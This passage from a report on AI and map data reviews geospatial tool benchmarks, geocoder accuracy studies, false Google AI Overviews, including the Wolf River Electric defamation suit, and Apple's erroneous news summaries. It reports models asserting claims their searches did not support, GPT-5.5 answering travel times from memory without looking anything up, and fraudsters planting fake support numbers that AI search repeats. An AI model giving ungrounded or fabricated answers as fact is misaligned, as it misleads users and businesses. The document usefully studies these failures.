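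1. The model picks out the name of the school and sends it to the geocoding tool.
2. Photon, an open-source geocoder, searches the map and returns a ranked list of matching places, each with an identifier.
3. The model chooses the place that it takes to be the school. It also translates "supermarkets" into the map's own tag, "shop=supermarket", and decides that the user wants five results.
4. The model sends the school's identifier, the tag and the number 5 to the nearest-neighbour tool.
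5. The database measures the distance from the school to the supermarkets on the map, sorts them and returns the first five.
6. The model writes the five names into its answer.

All the arithmetic happens in step 5, without the model. The model refers to the school by its identifier instead of its coordinates, which saves tokens and leaves fewer digits for it to miscopy.

The tools are deliberately narrow. For example, the range-search tool does not accept place names, so the model has to geocode the name first and look at the result. If the tool did both steps, it could match the wrong school and return a plausible list of supermarkets near it, and nothing in the result would reveal the mistake.

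The model still has decisions to make, such as what "nearest" means, because Limo has one tool that measures in a straight line and another that measures along roads and paths. *From answers to addresses*, an article by Mapbox, which sells map services, shows how much the two can differ. Two addresses in Milwaukee are about 890 metres apart in a straight line, but a river and a railway run between them, and the walk takes almost 23 minutes. When asked whether one was within a 15-minute walk of the other, GPT-5.5 with web search wrongly said yes in 9 of 18 runs. A model with Limo could make a similar mistake by choosing the straight-line tool, even if the tool measured the distance correctly.

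### Two other tool servers

Limo connects to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to outside programs. Other developers have built map tools on the same standard, and Choudhary and colleagues tested two open-source sets of these tools with GPT-6 Luna on the same map extract. The set from NERV Systems scored 50.8%, and the set from a developer called a-tsitanov scored 75.8%.

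Most of the difference comes from missing tools. The a-tsitanov server can't compute routes, and the model scored 0% on routing with it. Finding a route requires searching a road network, which a list of nearby objects can't replace. The NERV server has no tool for spatial joins, and the model scored 0% on those. Without one, the model would have to search around each place in the first group separately and then match up the results itself.

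A model can sometimes manage without a dedicated tool, however. The a-tsitanov server has none for routing, directions or joins. A model that scored zero on all three could have reached at most 57% overall, but this one reached 75.8%, so it must have averaged at least 65% on directions and joins. The server lets a model write its own database queries, which is slow for these tasks but evidently often works. This setup used 46,900 tokens per question, more than twice as many as Limo.

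Such queries are harder to write for more complicated questions. *GS-QA* (Saeedan, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach and others on 2,800 questions about American places. One example asks for four-star hotels within 50 kilometres of a university in the direction of Los Angeles Airport. The systems handled simple conditions reasonably well, but their accuracy fell sharply on complex conditions and on questions with numerical answers.

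The comparison between servers also favours Limo. Limo's developers chose the seven operations, and Limo has a tool for each. The correct answers also came from the programs Limo uses, Photon for addresses and GraphHopper for routes. The NERV server uses a different routing engine, OSRM. If OSRM preferred another reasonable road that was 2% longer, the answer would count as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison mixes the design of the tools with the effects of the software behind them, but they don't separate the two.

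### The errors that remained

The few mistakes with Limo were nearly all about what words mean. In two of three runs of one spatial join, the model searched for a category of place by name instead of by tag, so it started with the wrong set of places.

The 12 questions with loose wording produced 3 errors in 108 attempts. Two answers measured a direction from the wrong Starbucks, although the question had identified the branch by the Chipotle restaurant next to it. The third listed a shipping business that didn't belong. No tool failed in any of these cases.

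GPT-6 Luna made about twice as many tool calls on these questions as on the plain ones, because it first had to find out what each phrase referred to. It scored 95.8% on them at low effort and 100% at high effort. The difference is only a few answers, so it is weak evidence that thinking longer helps, though it might help with interpreting a phrase.

### One map for the tools and the answers

The correct answers in LimoBench come from the same OpenStreetMap extract that the tools search. A score of 99.3% therefore means that the model almost always reported what the database contains, but it doesn't measure whether the database is accurate.

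If one of the five supermarkets near the school closed last year but is still on the map, a model that lists all five gets full marks. Somebody who walked round the neighbourhood and replaced the closed one with the next-nearest supermarket would score 0.8. Ask Maps recommended a pizzeria in Portland almost two years after it closed, and that answer would have counted as correct if the map still listed the pizzeria.

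The benchmark also leaves out the opposite case, a real place that is missing from the map, because the researchers kept only questions that the database could answer. A model is most likely to guess when its search finds nothing, but no question tests whether a model with tools will report the empty result instead.

The researchers wanted to find out whether models can use spatial tools, so it was reasonable to use a shared map, which removes other sources of error. But a driver needs to find the actual pharmacy, and other studies give some idea of how much its location can differ from the database entry.

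A model could score 100% on LimoBench even if its map data were out of date. *Using Persistent Homology to Analyze Access to Heterogeneous-Quality Resources and Heterogeneous-Severity Nuisances* (2026), a mathematical study of access to amenities, started with 949 bars and pubs in Chicago from OpenStreetMap. After checking them against Google's listings, the researchers kept 734, and they think outdated map data probably explains most of the difference. If 77% of listed bars are still there and closures are independent, all five bars on a list would still be there about 28% of the time. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some of the 215 excluded bars may have been dropped because their names didn't match, and supermarkets close less often than bars.

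Commercial data has other weaknesses. Padilla (2026), in *Wrong yet Confident*, tested geocoders on 24,501 household delivery points from a pandemic food programme in and around Bayamón, Puerto Rico. He asked each geocoder for the address at a point, then for the coordinates of that address, and measured the distance between those coordinates and the original point. Google returned a street address for 13,221 of the points, and for 10% of these the distance was more than two kilometres. The figure was 0.5% for HERE, another commercial map provider, and 0.04% for Nominatim, which uses OpenStreetMap.

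The worst Google result was 56 kilometres off and the worst HERE result was 107 kilometres off. The providers had labelled all 30 results that were more than ten kilometres off as their most precise kind of match. These errors came from conventional software without a language model, and a model that used such a geocoder flawlessly would repeat them.

Puerto Rico is an unusually hard test because many of its addresses follow a local system of housing developments and lot codes. Google sells a separate address-checking service that handles them. Nominatim did so well partly because volunteers had mapped the island in detail after Hurricane Maria. The result is better evidence of how uneven map data is than of which provider is best.

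The best evidence on assistants that search outside sources comes from Bali. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of the island, then asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity for recommendations. All four could search the web. Their 2,208 answers mentioned venues more than 12,000 times. Only one name, which came up ten times, was probably invented, but the assistants recommended permanently closed venues 93 times.

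Once a model can search, stale data seems to be a bigger problem than invented places. This finding calls for caution because the audit could not match 1,511 mentions to any venue. It also checked whether a place existed, not whether the description was true, so a bar recommended for pizza it has never sold would have passed. Pitenin's employer, Norly, paid for the study and sells tools that help restaurants appear in AI answers. It has an obvious interest in the study's main finding, that assistants never mention most venues, but less of an interest in how many closed restaurants they recommend.

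### Harder questions

LimoBench excludes words such as "quiet", "family-friendly" and "downtown" because nobody can say exactly which places they cover. This makes the marking fair, but it also leaves out much of what companies advertise, since drivers have little need for a language model for simple requests such as finding the nearest supermarket.

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with map tools on 1,088 tasks in six cities. These included questions closer to the advertised kind, such as finding a quiet vegetarian café that takes reservations and is within a ten-minute walk of Oxford Street. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed 27.8% of the tasks. The next version of that model answered all of LimoBench's plain questions correctly.

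The best score for finding suitable places, one of the easier tasks, was 38.0%. No model scored above 8.7% on planning a trip over several days. The researchers used a language model to sort the failures by cause, and the largest group, at 37%, was claims about places that nothing in the tested model's searches supported. Models with access to a map evidently still make things up when the map has no field for what the user wants.

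Marking was stricter than in LimoBench, which accounts for some of the gap. Some tasks required the model to look up evidence for its choice, so a correct guess could count as a failure.

Zhou and colleagues also changed conditions while the models were working. For example, a restaurant might become unavailable after the model had checked it. On 149 tasks, the average success rate fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, and to 4.0% when unrelated changes happened as well. Models made most of their searches early on and often didn't check again. In a separate test, three models had a success rate of 16.3% when told about every relevant change, compared with 7.2% when they had to discover the changes themselves and 21.9% when nothing changed. Drivers on long journeys face a similar problem, since a petrol station that was open when they set out may have closed by the time they arrive.

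*MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real spoken requests to the Chinese navigation app Amap. These include "Where am I?" and requests for an arrival time, both of which Gemini failed to answer correctly on Android Auto. The best model in the main comparison, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, handled 69.1% of requests correctly. It gave a complete answer to 84.4%, so about 15% of requests ended in a complete but wrong answer, and about 16% in no usable answer. Users will notice immediately when they get no usable answer, but they may not notice when an answer is wrong.

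Requests with conditions, such as a route that avoids a particular road, were the hardest. The models tested date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Several of the researchers work for Amap. The correct answers came from Amap's own services, so the benchmark also measures agreement with Amap's data.

A model's accuracy can depend on which tools it has, not only on whether it has any. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as which county in Nebraska is farthest from Carhenge, a roadside monument, and what the median age there was in 2019. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.5 out of 100 without tools, 40.0 with Google Search, Google's grounding service for Maps and the ability to run code, and 86.0 with a full set of geographic tools. The Google researchers say they wrote the questions around the geographic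 tools, so the high score with them is unsurprising. The lack of any gain from the basic tools is more informative, though the Maps service isn't meant for questions about county boundaries and census figures.

### Companies that sell map tools

Map companies have started selling this kind of grounding to developers of AI assistants. Their general argument that a model should leave geography to a map engine is consistent with the LimoBench results, but their evidence for their own products is weaker.

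HERE Technologies' *Thanks to HERE Location Reasoning, your AI knows where it is* (2026) promotes a service for cars and other uses. In one example, a driver wants to refuel before the motorway at a station that a seven-metre van can enter. The model interprets the request, and HERE's software works out the route, finds the start of the motorway, checks access for the van and ranks the stations by travel time.

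HERE calls this "offloading" and contrasts it with grounding, where it argues the model gets outside information but still tries to do the spatial reasoning itself. The distinction is useful, although Limo's makers use "grounding" for what HERE calls offloading. HERE goes too far when it writes that offloading "removes the source of error", because it removes only one source. In Padilla's test, HERE's geocoder placed a household at a highway entrance, 1.2 kilometres away by private road, and labelled the result as accurate to the house number. HERE also mentions "hundreds of examples" of models getting maps wrong, but its article contains no test of its product.

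Mapbox ran a test and published the code. It asked GPT-5.5 with web search for the locations of 26 places and compared the answers with those from a geocoder run by the US Census Bureau. The median error was about 270 metres, and in eight cases the model had found a different business with a similar name. Web pages rarely include coordinates, so the model has to estimate them or take them from whichever listing seems to match.

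Mapbox didn't test its own coordinates the same way, so the figures show that web search is a poor source of coordinates but not how accurate Mapbox's are. In the Milwaukee example, the correct walking time came from Mapbox's own routing service. The company describes its walking and driving examples as single cases, not a sample.

Its cost figures are easier to accept, since they follow from how much text the model has to read. Looking up a place by name cost about 4 cents with web search and 0.6 cents with Mapbox. LimoBench's finding that tools doubled the cost doesn't contradict this, because it compared them with a model that looked nothing up.

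Mapbox also reports that when GPT-5.5 could choose whether to search the web for a travel time, it did so in only a third of runs and answered from memory in the rest. The answers from memory cost less, but they were not based on any web page or routing engine. LimoBench could hardly have detected this behavior, because it instructed the model to use its tools.

The article leaves out questions like "best taco spots in town". Mapbox explains that its index has no field for "best", and suggests that the model first search the web for candidates and then look each one up on the map. The map lookup would supply a correct address and might catch a restaurant that has closed, but it would not check whether the restaurant sells tacos or whether they are good.

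## AI Overviews: summaries of local businesses in Google Search

Many people look up a business in Google Search before they open a navigation app. For most of Google's history, the results page showed a ranked list of links and, for a local business, a panel with its place record. Since May 2024, the page has often opened with an AI Overview, a summary that a Gemini model writes from web pages. An overview appears without the user asking for it, unlike an answer from Ask Maps.

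*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) mentions that early overviews advised people to eat rocks for nutrients and to glue cheese onto pizza. Fortune (2024) compared such results to "Google bombing", a prank in which people linked a phrase to a page until the page came up first in searches for that phrase. A search for "miserable failure", for example, led to George W. Bush's biography. Unlike Google bombing, which could only move an existing page up the results, an overview can contain a sentence that nobody has published.

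Google expanded AI Overviews from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025. The feature now reaches 2.5 billion users a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of health answers.

### How several pages become one answer

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) summarizes what Google has disclosed about how it generates overviews. Google's systems first check whether an overview would add anything to the ordinary results and is likely to be of high quality. A custom Gemini model, working with Google's ranking system and knowledge graph, then condenses the retrieved pages into one answer, with links to the pages that are supposed to support it.

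The phrasing of a search strongly affects whether Google shows an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 13.7% of them produced an overview. The share was 64.7% for questions and 3.4% for two-word searches that weren't questions. If local searches follow the same pattern, someone who types a pharmacy's name will usually get links and a place record, while someone who asks whether it is open on Sunday will often get a generated answer first.

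Suppose the pharmacy's record gives its closing time as 9 p.m., an old directory gives 6 p.m., and a reviewer once found it shut on a Sunday. On a page of links, the user can see the source of each claim and will probably trust the record. The model has to produce one answer. If it writes "open until 6 p.m., closed Sundays", the overview contradicts the record below it and links to two pages that seem to confirm those hours.

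Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, reports that the overview linked to a Facebook page without the date, a vague travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

The model can also give a wrong answer when its source is right. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organization's list of inductees, which includes him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. In late 2025, a Toronto data analyst asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview displayed the answer that there were no credible reports of the death, directly above a newspaper headline about it.

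Users can't always find the source of an overview's error by scrolling down to the search results. Google describes overviews as backed up by "top web results", but Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites that overviews cite don't appear on the first page of results for the same search.

### The specials at Stefanina's

In 2025 customers began asking Stefanina's, a pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, for deals it didn't offer. Two of the deals, a second pizza for $4 and a large pizza for the price of a small, came from AI Overviews. Eva Gannon, whose family has had the restaurant for 25 years, described both to WSB-TV and said that some menu items in the overviews were wrong too.

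In a Facebook post, the restaurant asked customers to check its own page or website instead. It complained of angry customers yelling at employees and said "we will not honor the Google AI specials". The AI Incident Database reproduces the post.

It isn't clear whether the model invented the deals. Gannon said the restaurant had never offered the $4 pizza, but also that if it had ever put out such information, that was 10, 20 or even 30 years ago. The model may have used an old coupon or menu that is still online. It may also have picked up another pizzeria's offer, much as Ask Maps apparently attributed another business's pizza to a Portland bar. The news reports don't list the pages that the overviews cited, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

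The owners had trouble correcting the error for a related reason. A restaurant can edit its hours in its place record, but an overview is new text each time and may differ between two searches made seconds apart. An owner who repeats a customer's search may therefore see a correct answer. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) identifies this inconsistency as a general weakness of generative search.

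### Planted telephone numbers

Google's AI Overview gave Alex Rivlin, a real estate developer, an impostor's phone number when he searched for Royal Caribbean's customer service. He wanted to book a shuttle for a cruise and hadn't found a number in the company's app. The impostor who answered was knowledgeable and took his credit card details. Rivlin later found $768 in fraudulent charges, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187*.

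Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* quotes a Washington Post reporter who found the number in both Google and ChatGPT, where it was also listed as a hotline for other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess. Android Authority describes a similar case involving Southwest Airlines, in which a user who asked how to fix a misspelled name got a number for scammers who charge hundreds of dollars.

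The scam is older than AI search. TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* explains that fraudsters publish a number on web pages that present it as a company's official helpline, then wait for people to find it. A system that looks for pages matching "Royal Caribbean customer service phone number" will find these pages because the fraudsters wrote them to match. The model then copies the number accurately, so the error comes from grounding the answer in these pages, not from hallucination.

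A user called a number that an overview gave for Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service, and the person who answered asked them to share their screen and accept a request for money. This case is more extreme because the service has no telephone line, only chat, as Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* reports. Every number for it on the web is therefore false. Companies rarely publish a page about a telephone line they don't have, so a search mostly finds fake numbers.

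Conventional search also led people to fake numbers, but it showed them next to the name of an unfamiliar website, which gave careful users some warning. An overview puts the number in Google's own text and moves the source to a link. Removing the fake pages helps only after a delay. OpenAI told the Post that many of the pages ChatGPT had used already seemed to be gone, and that its information can take time to update.

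A single web page can be enough to put a false claim in Google's answers. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post ranking himself first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's answer to a search on the subject put him first and cited his victory. Google spokesperson Ned Adriance responded that most such examples come from searches people wouldn't actually do, and that Google's ranking protections block the overwhelming majority of spam.

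Adriance has a point, because Germain picked a subject that no other pages covered. One false page should matter much less among hundreds of accurate ones. But many small businesses have only a handful of pages about them, so a false post about a local plumber might have almost as little competition as Germain's did.

### Measuring the error rate

Xu and colleagues made the most thorough recent measurement, although they tested whether overviews match their sources, not whether the overviews are true. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

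The estimate that 11% of claims lack support is probably too high, because the researchers couldn't read the social media posts that some overviews cited. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in those overviews, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

The New York Times commissioned Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to test the accuracy of AI Overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with known answers. It used GPT-5 to check whether each overview had the right answer and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the sources supported it.

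| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending topics in the US | Hard factual questions |
| Dates | March–April 2026 | October 2025 and February 2026 |
| Overviews with the right answer | Not measured | 85%, then 91% |
| Claims that the sources supported | 89% | 67% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 42% | 44% of correct ones (February) |

The two studies report very different results for individual claims, partly because Oumi checked each claim only against the passages that Google had highlighted, while Xu and colleagues read the whole page. Answers to obscure questions are probably also harder to source than news. By the end of its test, Oumi rated only 39% of overviews as both correct and fully supported.

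AI Overviews became more accurate between October and February, when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but their links became less useful for confirming answers. The share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

Google rejected Oumi's study. Adriance said it had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their usual result on a version of the test that Google has cleaned up. But three points would still be a third of the 9% error rate. Google's other objection is stronger, because few people ask Google questions like SimpleQA's, and the error rate on ordinary searches could be lower.

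Neither study measures errors about local businesses. More than half of the trending searches were about sport, and searches for a small business such as the pizzeria in Wentzville don't trend. Checking whether the cited pages support an answer would also misjudge answers about local businesses. Weather overviews did very badly in the study by Xu and colleagues, where the cited pages supported only 48% of claims in the category that contained most of those overviews. Google had probably taken correct temperatures from live data, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. Similarly, a correct closing time from a place record would fail if the cited page had an old one. The fake Royal Caribbean number would pass because the cited pages contained it.

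### From a 9% error rate to wrong answers per hour

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. Multiplying the number of searches by the 9% error rate gives the number of wrong answers only if every search produces an overview. TechSpot in effect assumes this and, using an error rate of one in ten, estimates 57 million wrong answers an hour. Chandler's *Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives 225 billion a year, which implies an overview on half of all searches. The share of searches with an overview that Xu and colleagues measured implies far fewer wrong answers.

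| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers per year | Per day | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 billion | 1.2 billion | 51 million |
| 50% | 225 billion | 620 million | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 62 billion | 170 million | 7 million |

The calculation for the last row is 5 trillion × 0.137 × 0.09. Both rates come from unrepresentative searches, so the result could easily be several times too high or too low. Even if the true error rate were 1%, the result would be about 19 million wrong answers a day.

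Unsupported claims also cluster in certain overviews, which the average doesn't show. The overviews in the study by Xu and colleagues contained about 13 claims each. If every claim had the same independent 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% of overviews would have had no unsupported claims, but the actual figure was 42%. The average means very little to a business with a persistent error in its overviews, such as one solar company in Minnesota.

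### Wolf River Electric's lawsuit

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels. On 2 September 2024 its employees found that Google was describing the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it. The company sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025.

Wolf River Electric's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), goes through the four sources cited for that statement. Two of them, a newspaper article about homeowners who had paid hidden fees for solar panels and a customer review, didn't mention a state lawsuit against Wolf River. The other two, a notice from the attorney general and a local news report, were about a real lawsuit from April 2022 against other solar companies and lenders, and didn't mention Wolf River.

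The model seems to have combined material about Wolf River with material about a lawsuit against its competitors. If the complaint describes the sources correctly, this is a hallucination in the strict sense, and a program that compared the sentence with its sources should have caught it. The overview also varied between searches, with one version dating the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024, according to PPC Land.

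Google's autocomplete made matters worse by suggesting "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. Google says such suggestions reflect real searches, so people who had read about the lawsuit may have caused the suggestion by searching for it, though the complaint doesn't establish this.

Wolf River makes five claims: defamation, defamation per se (where the law presumes harm), defamation by implication, violation of Minnesota's deceptive trade practices law, and a request for a declaration of its rights. It names customers who cancelled, including one with a $150,000 contract. The cancelled contracts it documents total $388,000, less than 2% of the $24.7 million it says it lost in 2024, so most of that alleged loss will need other evidence. It later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

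Google said publicly that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen" and that it had acted quickly to fix the problem. PPC Land reports that a search on 11 November 2025 still brought up the false claim about a lawsuit, eight months after Google received the complaint.

So far, the two sides have argued in court over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court on 9 June 2025. Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to state court on 9 January 2026 because Google had acted 87 days after learning how much money was at stake, and the limit was 30. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports the decision, which doesn't address whether Google defamed anyone. News outlets had reported no later ruling by early December 2026.

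The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. A private plaintiff has to prove only that the publisher was negligent, while a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Wolf River's customers also believed what they read, whereas radio host Mark Walters lost a case against OpenAI in Georgia because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false claim about him had not believed it.

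Google might defend this case with an argument it made in another. In January 2026 it told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users wouldn't take an overview as fact because it comes with disclaimers, as the legal news service Mealey's (2026) reported. That argument is hard to reconcile with Google's assurance that top web results back up its overviews. In Wolf River's case, users had to click "Show more" to see the disclaimer, which advised them to consult a professional for legal advice.

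Two courts have let such suits against Google proceed, at least in part, but neither ruling found Google liable. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over false statements by Google's AI (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). The ruling, covered in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), left the new legal questions open. In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of a suit by the author James Keene go ahead. Keene alleges that overviews described him as serving a life sentence. He also claims that false statements continued into late September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

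In a decision that became public in June 2026, a Munich court held that an overview is Google's own content and that a disclaimer telling users to verify it does not protect the company. The court also ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims, according to ASIS International. Google said it would appeal.

### Liability for a wrong address or route

A victory for Wolf River would not settle who is liable for a wrong address. Defamation law protects reputation, and a pharmacy's reputation doesn't suffer because an overview puts it at 216 Main Street instead of 214. An overview that lists an open restaurant as permanently closed could drive away many customers without harming the restaurant's reputation. Its owner would probably have to bring a different kind of claim. American law recognizes claims over falsehoods that harm a business, but they usually require proof that the publisher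 knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was. Wolf River's deceptive trade practices claim might be more relevant to such an owner than its defamation claims.

A driver harmed by a wrong route has not been the subject of a false statement. A court would have to decide whether the company owed the driver a duty of care, whether the wrong answer caused the harm, and whether a sensible person would have kept following the route after seeing the road. Defamation cases don't raise these questions. Rivlin is in a similar position, since the fake number cost him $768 but made no claim about him.

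If courts in the defamation cases treat generated text as the company's own statement, a navigation company could not defend an invented address or travel time as somebody else's content. If a disclaimer doesn't protect a company from liability for an overview, a similar warning in a navigation app may not protect it much either, especially if the driver only hears the answer.

Where an error came from could affect who is liable. Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for information that other people provide. Google would have a better argument under that law if it copied a telephone number from a fraudster's page than if it described a lawsuit that appeared on none of the pages it cited.

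## Two withdrawn features: Apple's news summaries and Google Earth's generated images

Wolf River Electric has been waiting since March 2025 for a court to rule on the false overview about it. Public complaints got two other AI features withdrawn much faster. In January 2025 Apple turned off AI summaries of news alerts after they attributed false headlines to the BBC and other publishers. In July 2026 Google removed an image generator from Google Earth one day after launching it. Neither feature gave directions, but both showed generated material where people expected a record, as a navigation app does when it generates a description of a restaurant.

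### How a headline changed on the way to the screen

Somebody at the publisher writes a news alert, the publisher sends it to its app, and the phone displays it. If several alerts arrive from the same app, the phone stacks them, and the user can open the stack to read each one. If an alert is false, the publisher made the mistake and can send a correction.

Apple changed this in the autumn of 2024 with Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, which uses a language model to condense the waiting alerts from one app into a single line. The model runs on the phone and has roughly three billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The largest models in GeoHaluBench are far bigger. Users could turn the summaries off, but publishers could not exempt their own apps' alerts, as TidBITS's *When Are Summaries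 Valuable?* (2025) pointed out.

The feature reached the UK in December 2024. That same week, some iPhones displayed a BBC News app notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reports that the same notification accurately summarized stories about Syria and South Korea.

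Apple's feature also produced false summaries of a New York Times alert in November and of alerts from two BBC apps on 3 January 2025. The BBC could not verify the screenshot of the New York Times alert. BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes the two BBC cases.

| What the story reported | What the phone displayed |
|---|---|
| The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu | "Netanyahu arrested" |
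| Luke Littler won his semi-final at the darts world championship | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" |
| Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian tennis player, is openly gay, which has had an impact on the sport | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" |

The first two errors come from leaving out a word that limits the claim. Without "warrant", an arrest warrant was reported as an arrest, and without "semi-final", a semi-final win was reported as a championship win. A program that cut headlines off after a fixed number of characters could lose the same words, but readers would see that the text broke off. The model turned what was left into a complete statement. Littler did win the final that evening, but nothing in the alert supported the summary that morning.

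The Mangione summary may have merged two people. The news was about a man accused of shooting another man, and a four-word summary with room for only one name made him both the gunman and the victim. Leaving words out can't explain why the other summary named Nadal, who is Spanish, when the story was about a Brazilian player. If the alert didn't name that player, the model may have supplied a famous name, much as a model in GPSBench mistook Rye in Australia for the better-known English town.

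Later tests suggest that Apple's model often fills in missing details about people. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics had the model summarize 70,000 texts in which a pronoun could refer to more than one person, as "she" could in "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late." Instead of leaving the reference open, 77% of the summaries tied the pronoun to a specific profession, and about two thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 other ambiguous situations, the model invented an association 15% of the time. A Google model a third of its size did so 6% of the time, so the small size of Apple's model doesn't fully explain the errors. The group tested the model through Apple's developer tools, and the notification feature may behave somewhat differently.

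All these false headlines are hallucinations. The model was given a few short, correct headlines and got some of them wrong, even though it didn't have to search for anything or choose between conflicting pages.

### Apple's label, suspension and relaunch

The BBC complained to Apple in December, and Apple declined to comment. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called on Apple to drop the feature. After the two false sports alerts in January, the BBC complained again, saying some summaries "completely contradict" its reporting, according to Silicon UK's *Apple To Update AI After False Headlines Reported*.

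Apple first responded publicly on 6 January, saying that the features were still in beta and that an update in the coming weeks would "further clarify" when a text was a summary. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) has the full statement. The summaries already carried a small icon, so the update would make the labels clearer without making the summaries more accurate. Critics said this wasn't enough. Jason Snell, who writes about Apple, wanted publishers to be able to opt out.

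On 16 January Apple went further and disabled summaries for all news and entertainment apps in test versions of its next software update, iOS 18.3. The suspension came after another false summary, this time of a Washington Post alert. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called it a rare U-turn. According to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025), Apple also put summaries for other apps in italics to set them apart from ordinary alerts.

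Those other apps presumably include the ones that send traffic and public transport alerts. A summary of a warning that a railway line will close after 10 p.m. could leave out the time as easily as the summary of Littler's result left out that it was a semi-final, and a passenger might then give up on a train that was still running. Apple withdrew the summaries only for the apps whose publishers had complained, although it used the same model for all of them.

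Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26. When users choose which kinds of app to summarize, the news and entertainment option shows a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." No other category has one, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. The public release followed in September, and each news summary now has a footer identifying it as generated by Apple Intelligence.

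Apple has said little about what else it changed. The best evidence of improvement is one person's experience. Ryan Christoffel wrote in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* that he used to see about one wrong summary a week across all his apps, but could not recall any in the months since the relaunch. If errors had continued at the old rate and occurred independently, the chance of seeing none in eight weeks would be e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But readers notice a false summary only if it looks odd or they open the original, and people who come to trust the summaries will open fewer originals.

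Christoffel also found no reports of new controversies in the first month. The summaries may have improved, but the footer could also partly explain the lack of reports. Publishers have less reason to complain about a false headline that carries Apple's name, because it embarrasses Apple more than the BBC.

The summaries are still available. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the current version, explains how to turn them on and choose which apps they cover. Its instructions don't single out news apps or repeat the advice to verify.

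### One day of generated images in Google Earth

Google Earth shows satellite and aerial photographs of almost any place, and 3D models based on such images. On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator called Nano Banana 2 to the web version. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) told users to zoom in on a place, tap "create image" and type whatever they wanted to see. Its suggestions included Pompeii as it looked in 78 A.D., a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo, a cabin by a lake and Google's campus as a science-fiction utopia.

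The software captured the current view and used it as the base for the new picture, according to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*. Users could refine the result with further requests and save it to a project, but could not download it. The feature launched worldwide with no waiting list.

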